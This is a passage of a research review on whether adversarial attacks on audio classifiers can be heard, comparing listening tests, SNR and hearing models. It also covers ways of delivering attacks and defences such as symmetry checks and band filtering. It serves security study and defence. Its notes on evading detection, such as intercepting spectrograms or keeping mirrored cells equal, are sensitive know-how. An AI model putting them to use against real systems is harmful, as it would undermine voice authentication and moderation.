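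Griffin-Lim can explain the low score only in Kreuk's test. It added reverberation and roughness to both clips in each pair, which may have covered a faint perturbation. But it could also have helped listeners match X, an exact copy of A or B, to the right clip. If the algorithm started from different random phases, the artifacts would also have differed between A and B. The listeners still scored only 54%, which suggests that the perturbation was faint compared with the artifacts. We can't infer from this how the same perturbation would sound in a clean recording.

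Speech might hide noise better than music in some ways, but worse in others. Kreuk's recordings had 8,000 samples a second and so contained nothing above 4,000 Hz, while the music went up to about 11,000 Hz. Kereliuk and colleagues found that the changes in their attacked music were largest at high frequencies, and Kreuk's clips could not contain changes above 4,000 Hz. Much speech data is also already noisy. One of Kreuk's two collections consists of speech sent over telephone lines, and Li's came from internet videos, so the listeners may have taken a little extra hiss for part of the recording. However, speech is full of short pauses, when there is no voice to mask a steady hiss like the one in *TransferBreaker*. If the speech attacks had produced a steady hiss as strong as the one in the music test, listeners should have found it at least as easy to hear.

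The remaining explanation is the difference in task. Listeners who merely expect a difference can get every pair right in a test like the one on music, but not in ABX. ABX is also harder, because listeners must remember which clip had the noise until X plays. That may be difficult when the difference is a faint change in tone colour, but "a small background noise" is easy to remember for a few seconds, so a listener who had heard it clearly would have scored far above 54%.

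The music listeners' description of the noise suggests that they did not imagine it, so the gap between the music and speech results needs explaining. Most plausibly, the music listeners heard a steady noise from a fairly strong perturbation, while the perturbations in the speech tests were weaker, better masked or both. For the two tests on log power spectra, this follows fairly naturally from the choice of features. In Kreuk's test, the artifacts and a small ε would be enough to explain the result. There is too little information about the Houdini test to choose between these explanations.

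Much of this could be settled with samples that are already online. Koerich and colleagues posted pairs of clean and attacked music, and Li's web page has speech attacked at seven strengths from 0.3 to 50. Giving both sets to the same listeners in the same ABX test would remove the difference in task, and the speech results would show at what strength people begin to hear the attack.

### Newer tests and attacks

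No ABX test of speech made by editing a spectrogram cell by cell appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest test is in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, where Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked programs that remove background noise from speech, aiming to make them turn clear speech into gibberish. They added the perturbation to the waveform, but after each PGD step they took the perturbation's STFT and reduced any cell that exceeded a limit based on masking, keeping the phase. An ABX test with audio and multimedia experts found the noise generally imperceptible, "with some variance between participants and samples".

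The four older papers leave out that variance, which also makes it plausible that one listener could hear the difference while several others guessed. The test is indirect evidence about spectrogram attacks, because Schwarzer and colleagues controlled where the noise went in both time and frequency, and FGSM on a spectrogram does not. But the test does show that speech can carry an effective perturbation that trained listeners mostly miss.

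Other recent attacks change the sound in ways that the older tests don't cover. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, a 2026 conference paper by Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, describes an attack that multiplies each band of a mel spectrogram by one factor for the whole clip, much as adjusting an equaliser or changing the microphone would. The attacker chooses only 64 or 128 numbers, one for each band, yet the attack caused large drops in accuracy on speech commands, musical instruments and everyday sounds. An edit this smooth should remain almost intact when the spectrogram is turned back into sound, and should add no hiss, so any audible difference should be a change in tone colour. Dettmer and colleagues judge small changes hard to notice, but say that a study with human listeners is still needed.

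In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the attacker perturbs the internal features of a network trained on speech rather than a spectrogram. A second network, called a vocoder, then generates an entirely new waveform from those features, so the result need not contain added noise in the ordinary sense. The method penalises abrupt changes in the features between frames and added energy above 6,000 Hz, since both tend to produce audible artifacts. An ABX test of such a recording would need a clean clip that had been through the same vocoder, for the same reason that Kreuk and colleagues put both of their clips through Griffin-Lim.

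## Do signal-to-noise ratios or models of hearing predict what listeners notice?

Listening tests take time and people, so researchers often report a number instead, usually the SNR. Koerich and colleagues did this in the first version of the music experiment, relying on the rule that noise at least 20 dB below the signal is imperceptible.

### Where the 20 dB rule comes from

Koerich and colleagues took the rule from *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019), a study of attacks on systems that recognise speech, speakers, sound events and music. Du and colleagues attribute it to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), the record companies' trade body, but cite no document. They also write that their own attack need not meet the rule, because they accept some noise as long as it doesn't affect what people perceive.

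The 20 dB figure seems to come from audio watermarking, which hides a mark of ownership in a recording. *Robust Audio Watermarking Against the D/A and A/D Conversions* (Xiang and Huang, 2007) lists it among the IFPI's requirements for watermarks, citing a book published in 2000. Under these requirements, a watermark should survive compression, added noise and similar treatment while the SNR stays above 20 dB. This is an engineering specification, and neither paper mentions a listening test behind it.

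Xiang and Huang's own results contradict the rule. They watermarked four recordings and used software that models hearing to rate the difference from 0 (inaudible) to −4 (very annoying). The table's last column gives the software's estimate of how far the watermark was above or below the level that the recording could mask.

| Recording | SNR | Rating | Watermark relative to masking level |
|---|---|---|---|
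| Flute | 30.0 dB | −0.05 | −22.6 dB |
| March | 23.7 dB | −0.19 | −16.3 dB |
| Drum | 21.7 dB | −3.91 | +15.9 dB |
| Dialogue | 15.6 dB | −3.77 | +4.2 dB |

The march and the drum recording both satisfy the rule, and their SNRs differ by only 2 dB, but the march is rated almost perfect and the drum recording nearly the worst possible. A likely reason is that a drum recording falls quiet between beats, which makes the watermark easier to hear. Xiang and Huang call the SNR "definitely NOT a good imperceptibility measure" and use the software's rating to set the strength of their watermark instead.

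Other work on watermarks suggests a much stricter limit. According to Garay Acevedo (2004), in *Audio Watermarking Quality Evaluation*, noise may be perceptible even at an SNR of 35 dB, when it has about a thirtieth of the energy the 20 dB rule permits. How much noise is tolerable also depends on the recording. Garay Acevedo still recommends using SNR to compare watermarks, mainly because most of the literature uses it.

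Du and colleagues asked 200 native English speakers, recruited online, to listen to 20 clean and 20 attacked recordings of single words such as "stop" and "left", which they could replay without limit. The attack had a mean SNR of 22.36 dB, so by the rule its noise should have been imperceptible. But 38.5% of the participants found the attacked clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy. Some of these answers may be false alarms, but we can't check because Du and colleagues don't report how many participants called the clean clips noisy.

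They nevertheless conclude that the attack is stealthy. Listeners identified the word in 92% of the attacked clips, against 93.5% of the clean ones, so the noise did not obscure the words. Only 7% of participants thought the noise came from the recording itself rather than from the loudspeaker or some other source, but about half reported hearing it.

The music experiment is an imperfect test of the rule. The BIM recordings made from STFT spectrograms had an average SNR of 20.19 dB, just above the limit, and Koerich and colleagues report that listeners noticed a difference in all of their pairs. But if the standard deviation of about 6 dB describes the spread between clips, roughly half of the clips were below 20 dB, and hearing the noise in those would not contradict the rule. Kereliuk and colleagues provide a clearer counterexample, since they could hear the perturbations in their own attacked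 music at average SNRs of about 27 to 35 dB.

### What a single average leaves out

Moving a perturbation to another time or frequency doesn't change the SNR, but it can turn an obvious hiss into something listeners can't hear.

In one version of their attack, Du and colleagues used a speech detector to keep the perturbation out of the pauses. In the recording they show as an example, pauses take up nearly a third of the time. Removing evenly spread noise from a third of a clip leaves two-thirds of its energy, which raises the SNR by 10 · log₁₀(3/2), or 1.8 dB. The measured averages rose by about that much, from 18.72 to 20.01 dB on one collection of speech and from 16.54 to 18.34 dB on another. A listener might notice a far larger improvement, because there is nothing in a pause to mask a hiss. (Noise that starts and stops with the voice could also draw attention, and they did not ask listeners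 to compare the two versions.)

An attacker could also make the perturbation more audible without changing the SNR. Suppose the perturbation is spread evenly over a five-second clip that includes a half-second pause. Moving all of its energy into the pause would make the noise there ten times as powerful, an increase of 10 dB.

The SNR can also count harmless changes as noise. Schwarzer and colleagues rejected the mean squared error as a measure for their attack on speech denoisers because a delay of a few milliseconds makes it very large but hardly affects intelligibility. The SNR has the same weakness because it compares the squared error with the energy of the signal. If a 1,000 Hz tone starts half a millisecond late, its peaks fall where its troughs were, so the difference between the two versions has twice the amplitude of the tone. The SNR is then −6 dB, although the tone sounds the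 same. The phase errors of Griffin-Lim can lower the SNR in the same way.

Listeners' scores in another watermarking study show when the SNR is useful. *High Resilience Diverse Domain Multilevel Audio Watermarking with Adaptive Threshold* (2017) compares four ways of watermarking speech, each at two strengths. It reports mean opinion scores, which are averages of listeners' ratings on a scale where 5 is the best. The last two methods are named after the mathematical transforms they use.

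| Method | Weaker watermark: SNR | Score | Stronger watermark: SNR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double embedding | 27.00 dB | 4.55 | 20.76 dB | 4.37 |
| Multilevel | 33.20 dB | 4.58 | 27.18 dB | 4.55 |
| DCT-SVD | 60.24 dB | 4.33 | 54.11 dB | 4.26 |
| DWT-SVD | 30.45 dB | 4.33 | 24.42 dB | 4.24 |

For every method, the stronger watermark has a lower SNR and a lower score. Across all eight results, however, the rank correlation between SNR and score is practically zero. One watermark at 54 dB scored lower than another at 21 dB, even though it had less than a two-thousandth of the energy. The scores span only about a third of a point, so some of the differences may be chance. Still, the pattern suggests that SNR can rank different strengths of the same perturbation but not different kinds of perturbation.

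SNR is an especially poor guide to audibility for attacks designed around masking. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition*, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that perturbations shaped by masking had more energy than unshaped ones, but the resulting audio sounded closer to the original. The attack with the higher SNR was therefore the more audible one.

### Software that imitates a listener

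PESQ, a speech-quality rating developed for telephone connections, compares an altered recording with the original after passing both through a simple model of hearing. In *FoolHD*, recordings altered with BIM scored 3.36 and those altered with FGSM scored 3.21, out of a maximum of 4.5.

We can't tell from either score whether a listener would notice the attack. Masuyama and colleagues rebuilt unattacked speech from 80 mel bands and got a PESQ score of 3.31, which is between those two scores. The comparison is rough because the recordings were different, but a score near 3.3 could evidently come from a perturbation or from resynthesis alone.

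Newer ratings come from neural networks trained on listeners' scores, and an attacker can fool these as well. Schwarzer and colleagues tried to use such networks to find perturbations that would lower the rated quality of a denoiser's output. The resulting perturbations instead made the denoiser produce sounds that misled the rating network. Lin and colleagues, whose listening test included identical pairs of speech clips, had set out to fool a speech-quality network in the same way. A good rating from a network is therefore weak evidence if the attacker used that network to compute the perturbation.

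*On the Human Evaluation of Universal Audio Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo and Santana, 2022) compared people's ratings of adversarial speech with the usual decibel measures. It concluded that these measures do not reliably indicate how similar two recordings sound.

### 18,000 pairs of music clips

The largest comparison of this kind is the musical similarity study by Liu and colleagues, whose forced-choice test was described earlier. They altered ten-second music clips in six ways, at varying strengths.

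| Change | Range of strengths |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1% to 100% of the music's RMS |
| Uniform noise | at most 0.1% to 1% of the peak in any sample |
| Noise in one frequency band | 10% to 50% of the energy already in the band |
| Pitch shift | up to 5 semitones up or down |
| Speed change | 20% slower to 20% faster |
| Compression of the loudness range | from 2:1 to 8:1 |

This gave 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. The number of original clips is unclear because the paper mentions both 1,000 and 3,000. The 200 volunteers, 50 of them with a musical background, listened on their own headphones. At least five people rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar), or about 450 ratings per volunteer. In the forced-choice test, they compared every altered version of a clip with each of the five others, and a version's score was the number of times people chose it as closer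 to the original.

Liu and colleagues then used the Spearman rank correlation to calculate how well various measures agreed with these scores. The correlation is 1 if a measure ranks the clips in the same order as the listeners and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table gives the results for the forced-choice scores. Its last column estimates how often each measure would rank two randomly chosen clips in the same order as the listeners, where guessing would give 50%. These estimates are rough conversions of the published correlations and assume normally distributed scores.

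| Measure | Correlation with listeners | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.26 | 59% |
| PEMO-Q, a model of hearing | 0.31 | 60% |
| Log-spectral distance | 0.32 | 61% |
| Fréchet Audio Distance, using MERT | 0.44 | 65% |
| MERT with a simple trained addition | 0.55 | 69% |
| The full trained model | 0.65 | 73% |

The ordinary ratings gave even lower correlations, from 0.18 for the SNR to 0.35 for the Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the two recordings. The network here was MERT, an existing model trained on a large amount of music.

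The log-spectral distance is the mean squared difference between two logarithmic (decibel) spectrograms. Its correlation of 0.32 means that even an exact measurement of the change in a spectrogram is a poor guide to how different two recordings sound, at least when the changes are of several kinds. PEMO-Q, which models the ear, did no better.

These low correlations may overstate the problem for attacks like FGSM, because two of the six changes are pitch shifts and speed changes. A slightly faster version of a song soon drifts out of step with the original, so the two waveforms look unrelated when compared sample by sample. The SNR is then about −3 dB whether the change is barely audible or obvious, so it can't rank such changes by how noticeable they are. FGSM instead adds noise without changing the recording's timing. Liu and colleagues don't report correlations for each kind of change,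 so we can't tell from the study how well the SNR would rank noise alone.

To improve on the existing measures, the researchers trained an addition to MERT. They trained the model to give an original clip and its altered version descriptions that were similar to each other and different from those of other clips. They did not train it directly on the listeners' scores, but used the scores to decide when to stop training. A simple version of the addition raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.55. The full version, which also took into account how the music changed over time and the type of alteration, reached 0.65.

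During training, the model receives the type and strength of each alteration, but the paper does not explain what it receives when rating a new clip. If it needs the same description then, it would have an advantage over the SNR that it would lose with an unknown attack. Even at 0.65, by the rough conversion, it would misorder about one pair in four. It may help an experimenter choose which recordings to play to people, but it can't replace listening tests.

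### Attacks that use a model of hearing

An attacker can also use a model of hearing to estimate how loud a perturbation can be at each moment and frequency while still being masked by the recording. The attacker then tries to keep the perturbation below that level. Playing the resulting recordings to listeners tests the model, because nobody should hear the perturbation if the model is right and the attack stays within its limits.

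Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried this on a network that transcribes speech. The attack made the network output a sentence the attacker chose for all 1,000 recordings. They used 100 of these in listening tests and compared them with recordings from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, which keeps the perturbation quiet but ignores masking.

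They also made examples meant to work after the sound had crossed a room, and simulated the room's echoes by computer. Masked examples not built for rooms never worked in these simulations. Examples built for rooms produced the chosen sentence about 63% of the time without masking and about 50% of the time with it.

For the first set of tests, the researchers recruited 80 people online. Each person did one of three tasks 20 times, wore headphones, and could replay the clips as often as they wished. One group heard single clips and said whether they contained any background noise. Another heard two versions of a clip and chose the more natural one. The third said whether two clips were identical. The researchers excluded three people who failed questions with obvious answers. They also ran the same tasks on the examples built for rooms.

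| Answer | Examples built for rooms? | Clean audio | With masking | Without masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Contains noise" | no | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| "Contains noise" | yes | 6% | 83% | 100% |
| Chose the clean clip as more natural | no | – | 66% | 82% |
| Chose the clean clip as more natural | yes | – | 89% | 97% |
| "Not identical" | no | 15% | 24% | 76% |
| "Not identical" | yes | not reported | 71% | 95% |

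The 15% figure for clean audio is the false-alarm rate, because both clips in those pairs were the same recording.

Masking clearly helped if the attack did not have to work when played aloud in a room. People who heard only one clip reported noise about as often in the masked examples as in clean speech, with no statistically significant difference. But the changes were still somewhat audible, because people who could compare two versions preferred the clean one 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

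The three tasks can be compared by estimating how often people heard the perturbation. The estimate assumes that people who hear it always answer correctly, and that everyone else answers as they would for clean audio, or guesses when they have to choose. By this estimate, people heard the masked perturbation in about 5% of trials with single clips, 11% of trials in which they looked for any difference, and 32% of trials in which they had to choose the more natural clip. The recordings came from the same attack, so the gap between 5% and 32% probably comes mostly from the task. A listener who only faintly hears noise may call two clips identical but will still tend to choose correctly when forced to.

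Practice also helped a little. Listeners were about 3 percentage points better at telling attacked speech from clean speech in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

The examples built for rooms were much easier to hear. With masking, 83% of evaluators still reported noise, compared with 100% without masking and 6% for clean audio. Masking reduced the distortion but didn't come close to hiding it, and evaluators preferred the masked version to the unmasked one 91% of the time. Qin and colleagues suggest that the false-alarm rate may have been lower, at 6% instead of 19%, because people recognise clean audio more easily after hearing examples with obvious noise.

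These results do not necessarily mean that the model of hearing was wrong, because Qin and colleagues allowed the perturbation to rise above the masking level. They penalized the excess but reduced the weight of the penalty whenever the attack stopped working. An attack that has to survive many different rooms needs a stronger perturbation, so more of it may have been above the masking level. We can't tell from the listening test whether this excess or an error in the model explains the results, because the researchers do not report how far the perturbations exceeded that level.

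### Fifteen expert listeners

Schwarzer and colleagues, by contrast, enforced the masking limit after every step of their attack on speech denoisers. They also lowered the limit by at least 12 dB, to at most a sixteenth of the original energy, because people had heard perturbations in earlier masking-based attacks. They extended the hearing model to include masking shortly before and after a loud sound as well as during it.

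Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers judged the result in an ABX test with 12 pairs of five-second clips. Two further pairs had an obvious difference, to check that the listeners were paying attention. All of the speech contained reverberation, as well as background noise 30 or 50 dB below the speech, and the noise may have helped to cover the perturbation.

The listeners were right 59% of the time on average. Schwarzer and colleagues calculated a one-sided 95% lower bound of 47.8%, so the score was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. If all 180 answers were independent, guessers would do this well only about 1% of the time. But everyone heard the same 12 pairs, so a few unusually easy pairs could have raised the whole group's score. The researchers used a method that allows for this, and they acknowledge that a less conservative test might have found a significant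 difference.

A mean of 59% would correspond to hearing the difference in about 18% of trials, by the same calculation as for the older speech tests, where the estimates ranged from 0% to 8%. These listeners were experts, and the attack had a harder task than most because it had to turn the denoisers' output into gibberish, so the higher estimate doesn't show that masking made the perturbation easier to hear. The comparison does show that even when an attack stays well within the limits set by a model of hearing, it can still be unclear whether people notice it.

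To make the attack work in simulated rooms, Schwarzer and colleagues reduced the safety margin from 12 to 6 dB, after which they could hear a slight crackling in the speech. A perturbation 6 dB below the masking level should be inaudible if the model of hearing is accurate. The model may be inaccurate, or the perturbation may have risen above that level, which is harder to prevent in a room because echoes change the perturbation before it reaches the listener.

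These masking-based attacks all alter waveforms, so they are only indirect evidence about spectrograms that are edited and then resynthesised. An attacker who alters a waveform can compare the perturbation listeners will hear with the masking level. Resynthesis spreads a spectrogram edit into neighbouring cells, so a perturbation that stays below the masking level in every edited cell may exceed it in some cells of the resulting sound's spectrogram. FGSM and BIM also have no masking limit, so the results of Qin and colleagues do not show that an ordinary attack on a spectrogram is as hard to hear.

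## Does an audible trace give the attack away?

A hiss exposes an attack only if somebody hears it and finds it odd. The chance of that depends first on how the attacker delivers the altered spectrogram. They may feed it straight to the classifier, turn it into a sound file and submit that, or play the sound in a room where the classifier's microphone picks it up.

### Feeding the spectrogram straight to the classifier

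The 2D networks in the music experiment received the edited spectrograms directly. Outside a laboratory, an attacker needs a way to get between the program that computes the spectrogram and the network that classifies it. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, describe one for systems that identify people by voice. If a customer's phone computes the spectrogram and a company's server runs the network, the attacker can write a fake version of the phone app. The attacker can also use ordinary security-testing software to alter the data on its way to the server, unless the app insists on a particular security certificate.

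The attack then involves no sound, so there is nothing to hear unless the defender turns the incoming spectrogram into audio. The network receives the full perturbation because the spectrogram is not recomputed. Travers and colleagues propose converting spectrograms to sound with Griffin-Lim to defend against a different attack, which hides a spoken command in noise, but they did not test this. A listener would easily recognise a whole command but could miss a faint hiss among the artifacts of Griffin-Lim, and would have no original for comparison.

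A company can close this route by accepting only waveforms and computing the spectrogram on its own server.

### Submitting a sound file

When an attacker has to submit sound, someone can listen to it, such as a moderator at a music site or a bank employee looking into a disputed login. Unlike the attacker, the listener usually doesn't have the original to compare it with. Released music is an exception, because the defender may be able to buy a clean copy and subtract it from the upload.

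The classifier computes its own spectrogram from the file, so the attack works only if enough of the perturbation survives resynthesis. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022) describes a black-box attacker who can only submit sound and read the predicted label. In its account, the attacker reconstructs a waveform from an adversarial spectrogram, and the system converts it back into a spectrogram that still contains the perturbation. The paper states that the reconstruction "does not pose a technical difficulty" because waveforms and spectrograms can be converted into each other.

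That is true of an STFT with its phases. A spectrogram has no phases, and an edited one usually matches no waveform exactly. In their experiments, they shrank each spectrogram to 128 by 128 cells, which would make it even harder to invert. With their software's default settings, the full spectrogram of a five-second clip has 1,025 rows and 216 columns, more than 13 times as many cells. They also treat spectrograms as colour pictures. If the attack changes red, green and blue separately, it can produce colours that don't correspond to any magnitude.

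An attacker who has the original recording could avoid some of these problems by resizing the perturbation to fit the full-size spectrogram, adding it and reusing the original phases. The enlarged perturbation would vary smoothly from cell to cell, so much of it might survive resynthesis. But Esmaeilpour and colleagues report no such experiment, and the only study they cite in support is the one on music.

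In that study, Koerich and colleagues gave the resynthesised sound to a 1D network, which classifies the waveform without computing a spectrogram. The result therefore doesn't show how a spectrogram classifier would label the same sound. Attacks don't always carry over to a network that takes a different kind of input. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019), adversarial examples generated using log-mel networks had the least success against a network that worked on raw audio. Koerich and colleagues also left mel spectrograms out of the test because even clean recordings were very noisy when converted back to sound.

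Other experiments support the claim better. Kereliuk and colleagues converted their attacked music to sound and back at every step and still fooled genre classifiers. Liu and colleagues' attack on a fake-speech detector also seems to have kept its full effect as sound, but Li and colleagues' attack on speaker verification lost most of its effect at the strength that listeners heard. An attacker can evidently make a sound file that works, but a perturbation that works on a spectrogram may not work as sound.

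A black-box attacker also has to compute the perturbation on a substitute network. Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested adversarial STFT spectrograms made for one network on two others, and between about half and three-quarters of them still worked. They fed the spectrograms in directly, so resynthesis could lower the success rate further.

### Playing the sound in a room

Anyone in the room can hear an attack that comes from a loudspeaker. They will probably hear it only once and have no original to compare it with, and a fan or passing traffic may cover a faint hiss. Playing the sound aloud also makes the attack harder, because the loudspeaker, the echoes and the microphone change the sound before the classifier computes its spectrogram.

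Esmaeilpour and colleagues, citing work from 2018, write that attacks on waveforms fail when played over the air. They also found that multiplying an adversarial waveform by a small random number restored the correct label. If so, changing the volume alone could defeat such an attack.

Later attacks account for how a room changes sound. In 2021, Eisenhofer and colleagues cited two groups whose attacks still worked when played through a loudspeaker. But tests by Qin and colleagues showed that these attacks have to be stronger, which makes them easier to hear. There is also some evidence that an attack computed on spectrograms can still work when played aloud, since Google Voice badly transcribed the clips that Cisse and colleagues played to a phone.

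Travers and colleagues consider this method less of a threat because the attacker has to be near the victim's microphone. An attacker can submit a file over a network more easily and from anywhere.

### An attack only has to sound plausible

Most research on audio attacks aims for imperceptible changes. Travers and colleagues define an attacked recording as imperceptible if people cannot distinguish it from the original under a variety of listening conditions. They argue that nobody can verify this, because whether someone hears a difference depends on their training and hearing, the equipment, the volume and the background noise. When they listened to attacks themselves, always on the same equipment, what they could hear varied with the volume and how hard they concentrated.

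They also argue that the perturbation doesn't need to be inaudible, as long as the recording is plausible. A recording is plausible if people trained to spot abnormal inputs for a given application think it could have come from a natural source, such as a noisy phone line. The attacker can then use a louder perturbation and perhaps a method that takes less computation, such as FGSM instead of PGD.

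Noise doesn't always make a recording suspicious, and a recording can be suspicious without it. For example, some attacks on speech recognition hide a command in a song. Bank staff who check a voice login will find a song suspicious even if they don't notice the command.

The point about verification is valid, but it applies to any claim that nobody can hear something. An ABX test with specified headphones, volume and listeners still shows how well those people can hear a perturbation under those conditions. Listening tests therefore remain useful, though the argument is a reason not to call an attack imperceptible without qualification.

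An imperceptible attack is plausible only if the original recording was. Travers and colleagues also hold that such an attack must be plausible, but many of the genuine recordings in their own study did not seem plausible to listeners.

### 119 listeners who had no original to compare

To test plausibility, Travers and colleagues recruited 150 people online. Each person first heard six training recordings (two genuine, two crudely altered and two altered with PGD) and was told the expected answers. Participants then rated 30 recordings one at a time as normal, abnormal or unsure, without hearing the originals. Three of the recordings were plain tones included to check that people were paying attention. The team excluded anyone who called a tone normal, could not hear the recordings or admitted to answering at random, which left 119 people.

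The genuine recordings were audiobook speech, and most of the attacks targeted a network that identifies speakers from spectrograms. The attacker changed the waveform rather than the spectrogram, using gradients computed back through the spectrogram calculation. One attack was ordinary PGD. A combined attack also tried to keep the spectrogram close to the original, and a feature attack made the network's internal values resemble those for another recording. In the table, ε is 0.1 for these three attacks.

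| Recording | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
| Genuine, chosen at random | 30.0% |
| Genuine, chosen because noisy | 46.2% |
| PGD | about 49% |
| Combined attack | 61.8% |
| Feature attack | 75.6% |
| Command hidden in a song | 93.7% |
| Inserted tones | 94.4% |

The PGD figure is a calculation from the published shares of "normal" and "unsure" answers. (Travers and colleagues write that the combined attack did 15 points better than noisy genuine speech, but by their own percentages it did nearly 16 points worse.)

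When ε was 0.001 instead of 0.1, listeners rated the PGD and combined attacks normal almost as often as clean genuine speech, with a gap of less than 5 points. They rated both attacks normal at least 13 points more often than genuine recordings chosen at random.

This comparison favours the attacks, because Travers and colleagues made them from recordings they had checked for excessive noise. The percentages in most rows also appear to come from only two recordings, each rated by all 119 people, so another pair might have given quite different results. The study gives good evidence that people often mistake genuine speech for abnormal speech, but only rough estimates for each attack.

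The attacks altered waveforms, so the study does not show how a resynthesised spectrogram would fare, but its noise levels can be roughly compared with those in the music experiment. If the samples run from −1 to 1 and the speech has a root mean square of 0.05, changing every sample by 0.001 puts the noise 34 dB below the speech, and changing every sample by 0.1 makes the noise louder than the speech. The SNRs of about 15 and 20 dB in the music experiment fall between these levels.

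### Faint noise heard alone

Someone who heard only the attacked version of a song from the music experiment would have to decide whether the faint background noise was in the original recording. According to Koerich and colleagues, the music collection draws on many sources to represent different recording conditions, so a little hiss might not seem out of place. It would probably be more noticeable in a modern studio recording of a solo flute.

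Same/different and ABX tests measure whether listeners can tell an attacked recording from the original, not whether the attacked recording would make them suspicious. A high score on either test doesn't show that the attack would be caught, because listeners could get every answer right and still find nothing suspicious about the attacked recording when it is played alone. A score near 50% can support a claim that the attack is well hidden, because people who can't hear a perturbation even beside the original are unlikely to become suspicious when they hear the attacked recording alone.

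Qin and colleagues found that people noticed masked perturbations in speech more often when they compared two versions than when they heard single clips. A similar test on music would play single recordings, including genuine ones with comparable hiss, and ask listeners whether anything suggested tampering.

False alarms would limit the value of such suspicions. Suppose one upload in 1,000 carries an attack, and moderators call recordings abnormal at the rates in the table for random genuine speech and the combined attack. Out of 100,000 uploads, they would flag about 30,000 genuine ones and 62 of the 100 attacked ones, so only about one in 500 flagged recordings would be an attack. Even if an investigator already put the chance of an attack at 50%, an "abnormal" rating would raise it only to 67%.

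### Checks that need no listener

A program can sometimes recognise an edited spectrogram without turning it into sound. For a frame of N samples, the Fourier transform gives N values, but every real waveform satisfies

|X(N − k, m)| = |X(k, m)|,

so the upper half of the frequencies mirrors the lower half. A frame with the samples 4, 3, 2 and 1, for example, has magnitudes of 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. The second and fourth values are a mirrored pair and must be equal. Many programs store only one of each pair, which gives a one-sided spectrogram, while others keep both and produce a two-sided one.

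FGSM changes the two cells of a pair independently. If the gradient is positive for one and negative for the other, an ε of 0.1 changes 2.83 and 2.83 to 2.93 and 2.73, which no real sound could produce. In a two-sided spectrogram with frames of 512 samples, each frame has 255 such pairs, so the chance that the attack happens to keep the cells equal in every pair is practically zero.

Travers and colleagues made FGSM and PGD examples for a network that takes two-sided spectrograms and found that neither attack preserved the symmetry between the two sides. They report that a one-line check for this symmetry caught all the spectrogram-level attacks they considered.

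They count the attacks by Koerich and colleagues and by Kreuk and colleagues among these, but the check could not have caught either attack in its original form. Koerich's music experiment used one-sided spectrograms with 257 rows, and Kreuk's attack used 65 mel bands, so neither had mirrored cells to compare. The result applies to the same methods when they are used on two-sided spectrograms.

An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by changing both cells of a pair equally, but this makes the attack less efficient. If the gradients are +0.5 and −0.3, changing the cells separately raises the loss by about 0.8ε, while changing them equally raises it by only 0.2ε. In the experiments by Travers and colleagues, an attacker who preserved the symmetry needed about twice the perturbation to do the same damage, and PGD with this constraint needed a larger perturbation than plain FGSM without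 it.

Resynthesis removes even this clue. Any real waveform has a symmetrical transform, so a spectrogram that the classifier computes from a submitted file passes the symmetry check whether or not the file contains an attack. The check is useful only against someone who feeds in the spectrogram directly. A defender who also receives phases could test whether neighbouring frames are consistent, which would work on one-sided spectrograms. That test is also useless once the attacker submits sound.

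Other checks are effective on sound. One attack on waveforms puts its changes between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, where people hear less well. Speech equipment that takes 16,000 samples a second normally removes most of the sound in that range, so a defender can filter it out. Travers and colleagues tried this on 150 recordings. After 1,000 rounds of the attack, the network correctly identified 31.3% of speakers without a filter, 79.3% with one that cut everything above 7,000 Hz and 92% with one that cut everything above 6,500 Hz. These filters would do more harm to music, which has real content at those frequencies.

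Some attacks are also easier to see than to hear. One removes parts of the spectrum that listeners would hardly miss, and Travers and colleagues spotted the gaps when they viewed an attacked file's spectrogram in ordinary audio software. They also noticed patches of unusually strong high frequencies. They think such signs could confirm an existing suspicion, but do not treat them as proof.

An attacker can trade some concealment in the sound for better concealment in the spectrogram. The combined attack halved the perturbation of the spectrogram, at the same loss of accuracy, by making the perturbation of the waveform about 1.25 times as large. But a defender without the original can't measure either perturbation directly, so it is unclear how much this trade would help in practice.

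### Forcing the perturbation into the audible range

If a classifier discards everything people can't hear, an attacker has to alter audible sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues built a speech recogniser, Dompteur, on this principle. It takes the STFT of the incoming speech, sets to zero every cell that is inaudible according to a model of hearing, and discards all frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The designer can raise the model's threshold by a chosen number of decibels to remove faint but audible sounds too. The researchers trained the recogniser on speech processed in the same way so that it would not depend on the missing parts.

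They attacked it with full knowledge of the defence, trying to get 50 recordings transcribed as "send secret financial report". The table gives the average SNR of the successful attacks, calculated over 16-millisecond segments so that quiet moments count as much as loud ones. The first row shows results for an unprotected recogniser under an attack that uses masking to hide its changes.

| System | Successful attacks | Mean SNR |
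|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that the defence made the noise 24.33 dB louder. That is the difference between the first row and the 12 dB margin, where only two attacks succeeded. The increase at the 6 dB margin, about 13 dB, is better supported because it comes from 46 successful attacks. The defence made recognition moderately worse for ordinary users. On clean speech, the word error rate was 5.9% for the unprotected system, 6.1% for Dompteur at a margin of 0 dB, and 7.8% at 14 dB.

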